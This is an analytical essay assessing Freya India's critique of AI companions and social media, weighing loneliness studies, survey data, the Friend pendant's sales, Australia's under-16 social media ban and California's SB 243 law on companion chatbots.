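*My boyfriend is a model*, an article on people who use AI companions, describes an earlier paper by De Freitas and colleagues, who found that talking to a companion over a week temporarily eased loneliness, and did so better than other online activities such as watching YouTube. India could accept this finding, since her complaint is that people who feel this relief stop looking for company.

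Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran the trial that comes closest to testing Freya India's complaint. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people.

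India's theory predicts this combination. But the trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so the change might have come from the time of year or from answering the same questions repeatedly. The results of the randomized comparisons were more mixed. Personal conversation left people slightly lonelier than open-ended conversation, but it tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The voices seemed to help at first, but the advantage faded among heavy users.

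The best-known result is that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. Bennett School (2025) attributes this to an analysis of over 40 million ChatGPT interactions, but that was a companion study. The loneliness result comes from Fang and colleagues' study of 981 people. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, averaging only about five minutes a day, and lonely people may have chosen to use it more. The result is a good reason to worry about heavy users, but it is weak evidence that the chatbot made them lonely.

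### The comparison with pornography

India returns to couples in a 2026 column for *The Washington Post*, where she calls romantic chatbots "a predictable step for a generation that grew up with online pornography". The Wheatley Institute's *Don't Let AI Teach Young People About Romance* quotes this passage. She argues that people hid their pornography use from their partners, while others praised it as healthy or mocked anyone who worried about it, and she hears the same things said about companions now. Her generation dates less and has less sex than earlier generations did at the same age, and fewer teenage girls say they want to marry. She writes that companions "may have similar consequences".

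The comparison of attitudes is persuasive, but the comparison of consequences depends on pornography having caused the trends she lists, and the timing fits poorly for sex among teenagers. In the US government's survey of high-school pupils, the share who had ever had sex barely changed between 2001 (46%) and 2013 (47%), the years when broadband brought pornography into most homes. It then fell to 30% by 2021. The spread of smartphones fits those dates better, although smartphones also made pornography easier to reach.

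AI companions also differ from pornography in that they can remember a man's bad day at work and ask him about it the next evening, whereas a pornographic film is the same for everyone who watches it. If that difference matters, companions could compete with a girlfriend in ways that pornography never did, and the comparison may understate the risk. They could also give a lonely man something that pornography couldn't.

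India's evidence about AI companions themselves comes from *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30. The Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University published it with the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage. Of the respondents who were dating, engaged or married, 15% regularly used a chatbot that simulates a romantic partner, and men were only slightly more likely than women to do so, according to the Wheatley Institute. Regular users were 46% less likely to describe their relationship as stable.

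In its article on Freya India's column, the institute says regular use "lowered the likelihood of being in a stable relationship by 46%". A one-time survey can't show that regular use had this effect. Unhappy partners may turn to chatbots, or something else, such as a restless temperament, may lead people both to use chatbots and to have trouble at home. Brian Willoughby himself leaves open which causes which, and AfroTech quotes him as saying that people in poor relationships may be "seeking out AI alternatives". To separate the explanations, researchers would have to follow couples from before either partner began using a companion.

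The size of the gap is also uncertain, because "46% less likely" can mean a 46% lower probability or 46% lower odds. If, for example, 60% of non-users call their relationship stable, the figure for users would be 32% on the first reading and 45% on the second. Both gaps would be large, but the second would be little more than half the size of the first.

A survey of couples could also miss some of the harm. It would leave out couples who had already broken up over a chatbot, and it couldn't show whether companions keep single people from dating, which India feared in 2023.

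### The Friend pendant and the size of the demand

In her book, India cites Friend, a pendant that listens to its wearer all day and replies by text message, as evidence that people want artificial friends. Dazed reported that Avi Schiffmann, then 21, announced the pendant in July 2024 at $99 and said the project reflected his own loneliness. India notes that the company had raised $8.5 million, and quotes comments under its viral advert as signs of demand. Mavuram answers that by October 2025, a year after the advert, Friend had sold only about 1,000 units and New Yorkers were defacing its subway posters.

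Mavuram's figure may be a little low. Sacra's *Built-In AI Beats Dedicated Pendant* puts sales at $348,000 by September 2025, or about 3,500 pendants at $99 each, and Verdict, citing *The Atlantic*, reports that customers had activated 1,000. The higher figure hardly helps India's argument, because Schiffmann had spent a million dollars on the subway campaign, according to The Nation (2025), nearly three times what the pendant had brought in. Investors' money shows what investors expect, and people comment on an advert for many reasons, including horror. Here India makes the mistake she criticizes in companies, which is to count attention without asking what it means.

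Friend is also an odd target for criticism of engagement-driven technology, because the company sold the pendant once, with no subscription, and earned nothing extra when people used it more. In October 2025 it shifted towards a web chatbot, and Schiffmann has said that Friend reached more than 200,000 users. If so, people were willing to try an artificial friend in private even though they wouldn't wear one in public.

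Surveys suggest that India was right about the demand, despite her choice of example. Common Sense Media, an American charity that studies children's use of media, found in 2025 that 52% of US teenagers regularly used AI companions. Belshaw, in *Well, the genie is out of the bottle on AI friends*, quotes a writer whose colleague asked a room of Los Angeles pupils whether they felt emotionally attached to an AI, and a third raised their hands. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Cuddling up to the computer*, the British government's AI Security Institute reported that a third of the citizens it sampled had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and nearly one in ten did so weekly.

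What counts as companionship varies between surveys. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% of American adults use AI for social, emotional and personal purposes. The survey asked about romantic chat and company when lonely, but also about personal advice and amusement, so the figure can include people who don't use AI as a companion, such as someone who asks ChatGPT how to word an apology to her sister.

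Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) covers a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people around the world. A third said they had an AI companion, and about 93% had at least one strong friendship in person. Since only about 7% lacked such a friend, at least 26 of every 33 companion users must have had one. India fears that chatbots will replace friends, but that hasn't happened for most of these young people. The figures are also a problem for Zuckerberg, because most of the users aren't the friendless people he says he wants to help.

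### People with nobody else

The best case for companions is about users who have few or no friends. *My boyfriend is a model* names disabled people among those whom companions could particularly help. Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and thirty of them volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. The survey had no comparison group, and people who had given up on the app were unlikely to be in it. Still, if Replika prevented even a few suicide attempts, that is a large benefit to weigh against a slight fall in socialising.

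Kay objects to the idea that such people have been deceived. She told Axios that most people who choose AI for companionship know what they are getting into: "We're lonely, not stupid." jasmi.news' *AI friends too cheap to meter* similarly criticizes those who describe AI as something corporations force on people, because chatbots appeal to real psychological needs. India partly agrees, since she thinks the need is real and the product inviting. Her title calls these worlds imaginary, though, and a user who knows that Jack is software is not mistaken about what he is.

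It is unclear whether isolated people benefit over months or years. Yutong Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI and found that people with fewer friends were more likely to use it for companionship, and that those who did reported lower well-being. As with the heavy users of ChatGPT, they may have been unhappy before they started using it.

In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) make an academic argument close to India's, that companion apps commodify intimacy through emotionally manipulative design. They adapt the theorist Lauren Berlant's idea of "cruel optimism", an attachment to something that stands in the way of the good life a person hopes to get from it. An example would be a lonely man who talks to a chatbot every night because he wants closeness, and so never risks asking anyone to dinner. India describes much the same trap in her image of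 sedated loneliness.

They differ on where to look for the cause. India blames technology companies but keeps returning to the loss of churches, neighbourhoods and families, while Muldoon and Parke concentrate on the products, including the racial and gender stereotypes in how companions look and behave. This focus gives them a better account of the customisable girlfriend than India had in 2023. She worried that women would fail to match the standard it set, whereas Muldoon and Parke ask why a company should sell obedience as a feminine trait.

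James Muldoon also interviewed users, which Mavuram faults India for not doing. New Statesman (2026) notes in its review of his book *Love Machines* that many of the people in it are desperate to open up but afraid to show weakness to other humans. One of them, Derek, started talking to a companion called Atlas during the pandemic and prefers him to his human friends because "we never quarrel and are always on the same page". Derek means this as praise, though India would take it as proof of her argument.

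## What India wants changed, and whether it would work

India gives her remedies one short chapter at the end of *GIRLS®*. Her essays and interviews fill it out.

### What she asks for

- Parents should keep children off social media until "at least 16", as India wrote in her 2023 essay on algorithms and repeated in her TRIGGERnometry interview.
- Adults should make room for play and let young people "just hang out with each other", with no supervision and no smartphones. This comes from "A Time We Never Knew", where India also repeats the age of 16.
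- Girls should delete the apps. India says this to Generation Alpha in the 2023 essay and to her readers in the book's conclusion.
- They should post less. That was the point of her viral essay on documenting everything, and in the interview she adds a rule: "you can commodify your work", but be very careful with your private life. She accepts that strangers will review her book, but she wouldn't offer them a marriage proposal.
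- They should notice when they are treating themselves like a product, and when swiping leaves them lonely, according to the conclusion as Fairer Disputations quotes it.
- They should look after other people and find faith, "not necessarily religious faith but faith in something more". The Gospel Coalition quotes this from the book's last pages.

India addresses all of this to girls and their parents. When Kisin asked whether she supported banning under-16s from social media, she said she tried not to talk about policy "because I don't know the unintended consequences", though her gut instinct is to love the idea. She also likes the sound of identity checks for pornography sites, but she fears that Britain's online safety rules could flag her own newsletter as harmful and make her readers prove who they are. In the same interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, she said the book rests on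 the assumption that the law can't help and that "companies won't do anything". She hopes instead to persuade young people not to want the products. So she proposes no law and no redesign of feeds or chatbots, although she blames their design for much of the harm.

Haidt, her employer, is much less hesitant about age limits. In an interview with Sayers (2026) for the website UnHerd, he defends them to right-wing readers who fear a "papers please" internet, where nobody can speak anonymously. India seems to share a little of that fear.

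She also has a literary reason for holding back on advice. She told The European Conservative that books about social media describe something horrific and then advise the reader to turn the phone screen grey, which she finds "so anti-climactic". She says a book that told her what to do wouldn't have persuaded her at 18.

### The life she has in mind

India's advice implies that close ties come first in a good life, though she never formally defines one. She thinks people often find out who they are through someone else, and that much of happiness comes from caring for others. She told TRIGGERnometry that young women instead learn to arrange their lives "so almost nothing is ever asked of them". Commitment matters to her for the same reason. When she asked her grandparents why they had got engaged and had children, they didn't really have an answer. She contrasts this with a generation that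 wants to rule out every risk before committing to anyone.

Patience appears in "A Time We Never Knew" as delayed gratification, the first item on India's list of what her generation lost. She calls privacy "the one haven you have", and writes in the book's conclusion that "the best love is quiet". In *We have absolutely everything*, a short response to the book from the Centre for Public Christianity, Moore sums up the ambition as becoming a better person instead of an optimised self.

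A user may be satisfied and still have none of this. India says she was so socially anxious at 14 that the worst thing she could have done was join an online forum for socially anxious people. The members would have told her that she was different from people who were merely shy, and that parties and phone calls would be too much for her, and she would have agreed with them. A survey of such a forum might well find that its members are grateful for it, but India needed to make phone calls to have the life she wanted.

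This is a problem for one of her remedies. She tells girls to ask how they really feel after using a product, and gives the example of feeling alone after talking to an AI bot. The test works for a girl who retouches a selfie and then feels embarrassed. But people in the research on companions often felt less lonely after a conversation, so a girl who followed India's advice would keep talking to the bot. India also writes in the book that "taking your emotions too seriously will only make you feel worse", a line Mavuram quotes. The two pieces of advice are compatible if India means a quick check rather than a long self-analysis, but a quick check wouldn't put a girl off a chatbot she enjoys.

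### Judging a product by its users' lives

Judging a product by whether its users flourish, meaning that their lives go well as a whole, requires looking at what happens when they stop using it. An 18-year-old student who moves to a new city in September and knows nobody might talk to a companion app every night. By March she has two friends she could ring in a crisis, and she opens the app once a fortnight. If the app helped bring about that change, it has succeeded, but to the company she is a subscriber who is about to cancel. Kisin made the same point about relationship influencers, who can't solve their followers' problems "because if they did, they're screwed", and India replied that this happens "in every sort of arena".

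Even if the company accepted the lost revenue, it would still struggle to know when it had succeeded. The student might open the app less because she has friends, because she prefers a rival app, or because she is too depressed to talk to anything, and its usage records would look the same in each case. The company could send her a questionnaire, but people who have stopped using an app rarely answer its emails.

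It would also need a comparison group, because many students make friends by spring anyway. If 60% of the new students who use the app have a close friend by March, compared with 55% of similar students whom the company put on a waiting list, the app has added five percentage points. If the waiting-list figure is 65%, the app has lowered its users' chances of making a close friend, even though most of them have made one and may well thank the app for it.

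Companies would also be tempted to cheat on any single target. A company that earned a bonus for every user who left could make its chatbot dull. A company that had to show its users were making friends would need to know whom they call and where they spend their evenings, and India objects to that kind of surveillance. Outside researchers could instead ask a sample of users a few questions twice a year, which would be less intrusive but also less precise. A student might still report that she is content with the chatbot and no friends. India would think she was missing something, but a survey couldn't settle that disagreement, because it is about what a good life is.

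### Who should act

Reviewers disagree with India about causes, which affects how they judge her remedies. Mavuram says the book is harsher on divorce, casual sex, pornography and the decline of religion than on Mark Zuckerberg, and points out that the American divorce rate has fallen by nearly half since the 1990s. The falling rate weakens the argument that divorce explains a decline in girls' mental health that began in the 2010s. It doesn't rule it out, because fewer people now marry and divorce figures leave out unmarried parents who separate.

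Mavuram also complains that India treats the economic forces as regrettable but not worth challenging, and leaves girls to opt out of them, and of therapy and medication too. Mavuram overstates the part about therapy. The Gospel Coalition's reviewer reads India as objecting to runaway diagnosis and prescription, not to treatment itself, and India told TRIGGERnometry that when everybody thinks they are ill, the people who need help find it harder to get. Mavuram is right about the economic forces, as India's answer to Kisin confirms.

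Some conservative reviewers would rather blame parents. Judy Gruen, in Jewish Journal, points out that someone took these 12-year-olds to Sephora, the cosmetics chain, or gave them a credit card. If India's picture is accurate, she concludes, "parents are more culpable than Meta". Gilholy (2026), in *When good girls go sad*, asks whether parenting is more to blame than technology for children being glued to screens. India's defence is that her mother gave her a phone when Instagram still showed posts in chronological order, and "didn't know that they changed the algorithm". That was a fair excuse in 2012, but it is a poor one for parents who have read India's book. The American Conservative's *Did Social Media Kill Girlhood?* argues that parents didn't create the problem but must create the solution, partly by putting pressure on state legislators and school boards.

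India has since answered some of her critics. *I'm Not a Soldier in the Battle of the Sexes* (India, 2026) appeared under a line saying that young women are miserable "for so many reasons", but that certain media outlets accept only the failings of men as an explanation. Their misery plausibly has many causes, but a long list makes it harder to say who should do what.

The Fairer Disputations reviewer defends individual remedies against Katherine Dee's complaint in *The Dispatch* that India offers only tenuous individual solutions to a systemic problem. The reviewer argues that the damage is spiritual, emotional, intellectual and relational, so the cure must be too, and that policy is "ill-suited" to needs people feel so intensely. She is right about some of those needs, since no law can make a girl like her own nose. But a girl who learns to like her nose can still open an app whose software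 searches for her next worry. Even this reviewer wishes the book had explained how India got free.

Van Weelden (2026), in *Lost Girls*, thinks India's advice repeats the problem. She quotes three of its instructions, "Aspire to be different!", "Be someone rare" and "Become an example", and says India has replaced one checklist with another, so girls still carry the burden of making themselves worthy. Van Weelden, who writes for a Reformed Christian magazine, wants the gospel in place of this advice. Mavuram, writing in a left-leaning political magazine, agrees that India has given anxious girls more to live up to, but wants India to take on the companies.

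### The girl who leaves alone

A reader commented under India's 2023 essay that when a parent takes the phone away, "suddenly your child is all alone", because her friends talk only on Snapchat and Instagram. Haidt calls this a collective action trap.

If eight friends plan their weekends in a Snapchat group and one of them deletes the app, she misses the invitations while the other seven hardly notice. If all eight delete it, they can text each other instead and nobody misses anything. So each girl has a good reason to stay as long as the others do, even if all eight would rather be rid of the app. The American students who would have paid for everyone to give up Instagram together were in much the same position.

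A girl who is unsure of her place among her friends therefore loses the most by following India's advice to "delete the apps", and she is the girl India most wants to help. More unsupervised time together would give her somewhere to go, if other children turn up. The parents of the eight could agree on a date for all of them to leave. A national age limit is meant to do the same for every group of friends at once. It is the most direct answer to this difficulty in India's advice, but she hesitates to endorse it.

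### Australia's age limit

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s holding accounts. Platforms that systematically fail to do so can be fined up to A$49.5 million. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports the first figures from eSafety, the country's online regulator. Between December and March, the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who used social media, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%.

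In a class of 30, that means about 26 children used social media before the rule and 24 did afterwards, so a girl who obeyed it was one of very few who left. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026) reports that most children aged 10 to 15 used the platforms as often as before, and that their parents knew less about what they were doing. Most of those who had accounts before the rule had kept them or opened new ones, which eSafety blames on the platforms' weak age checks.

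Although use fell only slightly, the fall in accounts may still matter to India's argument. A girl who watches YouTube without an account can still see things that upset her, but she has stopped marketing herself there. Some children, however, were using someone else's account.

Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a study in which Courtney Barnes and colleagues at Australia's University of Newcastle followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 from before the rule until three months after it. More than 85% of the under-16s still used restricted platforms. Between 15% and 19% of adolescents reported using a fake account, and between 9% and 29% reported using someone else's. Daily use held steady at ages 12 and 13, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16, whom the rule doesn't cover. The older teenagers give a rough idea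 of what might have happened without the rule, so the rule may have limited use among 14- and 15-year-olds. But with only 408 participants, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Neither study can show whether girls are happier without social media, because so few of them left. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots, but too few children left social media to test the fear that those shut out of Instagram would turn to chatbots.

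The Australian government compares its social media ban to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Teenagers break drinking laws too, but parents can point to those laws when they say no. India ought to find this appealing, since she told The European Conservative that young people "want to know what's normal" and have been left to set their own boundaries.

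Some children are worse off under the rule even when it works. *‘I’ve lost my friends’* (Close-Brown, 2026) describes Indy, an autistic 14-year-old who used to make fan videos of her favourite shows and games for Instagram and TikTok. If anything there felt unsafe, she asked her parents or sisters about it. Disability groups warn that the rule could isolate children like her. India's remedy of more time together in person depends on having suitable friends nearby, but a girl with an unusual interest may have found friends who share it only online.

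An age limit also leaves the products unchanged for everyone over 16. On a podcast by EFF, an American digital-rights group, an Australian guest paraphrased her government's public case as "We don't have time to fix these spaces." The government now says it will address them too. Anika Wells, the communications minister, told BBC Radio 4 in June 2026 that the next step is a "Digital Duty of Care", which would require technology companies to prevent harm systematically. Freya India has not asked for anything like this, though it would come closer than an age limit to addressing the fault she describes in feeds.

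### California's law on companion chatbots

California already regulates the design of AI companions through SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. At least every three hours during a continuing conversation, it must remind the minor that the chatbot isn't human and suggest taking a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

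An earlier draft also dealt with engagement. It would have required companies to stop their chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed that part before the bill passed. A 15-year-old who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every evening, and sees no friends all week, would never get the three-hour reminder.

From July 2027, chatbot companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The reports should help the state see whether chatbots respond to emergencies, but companies won't have to find out whether a 15-year-old user has anyone else to talk to.
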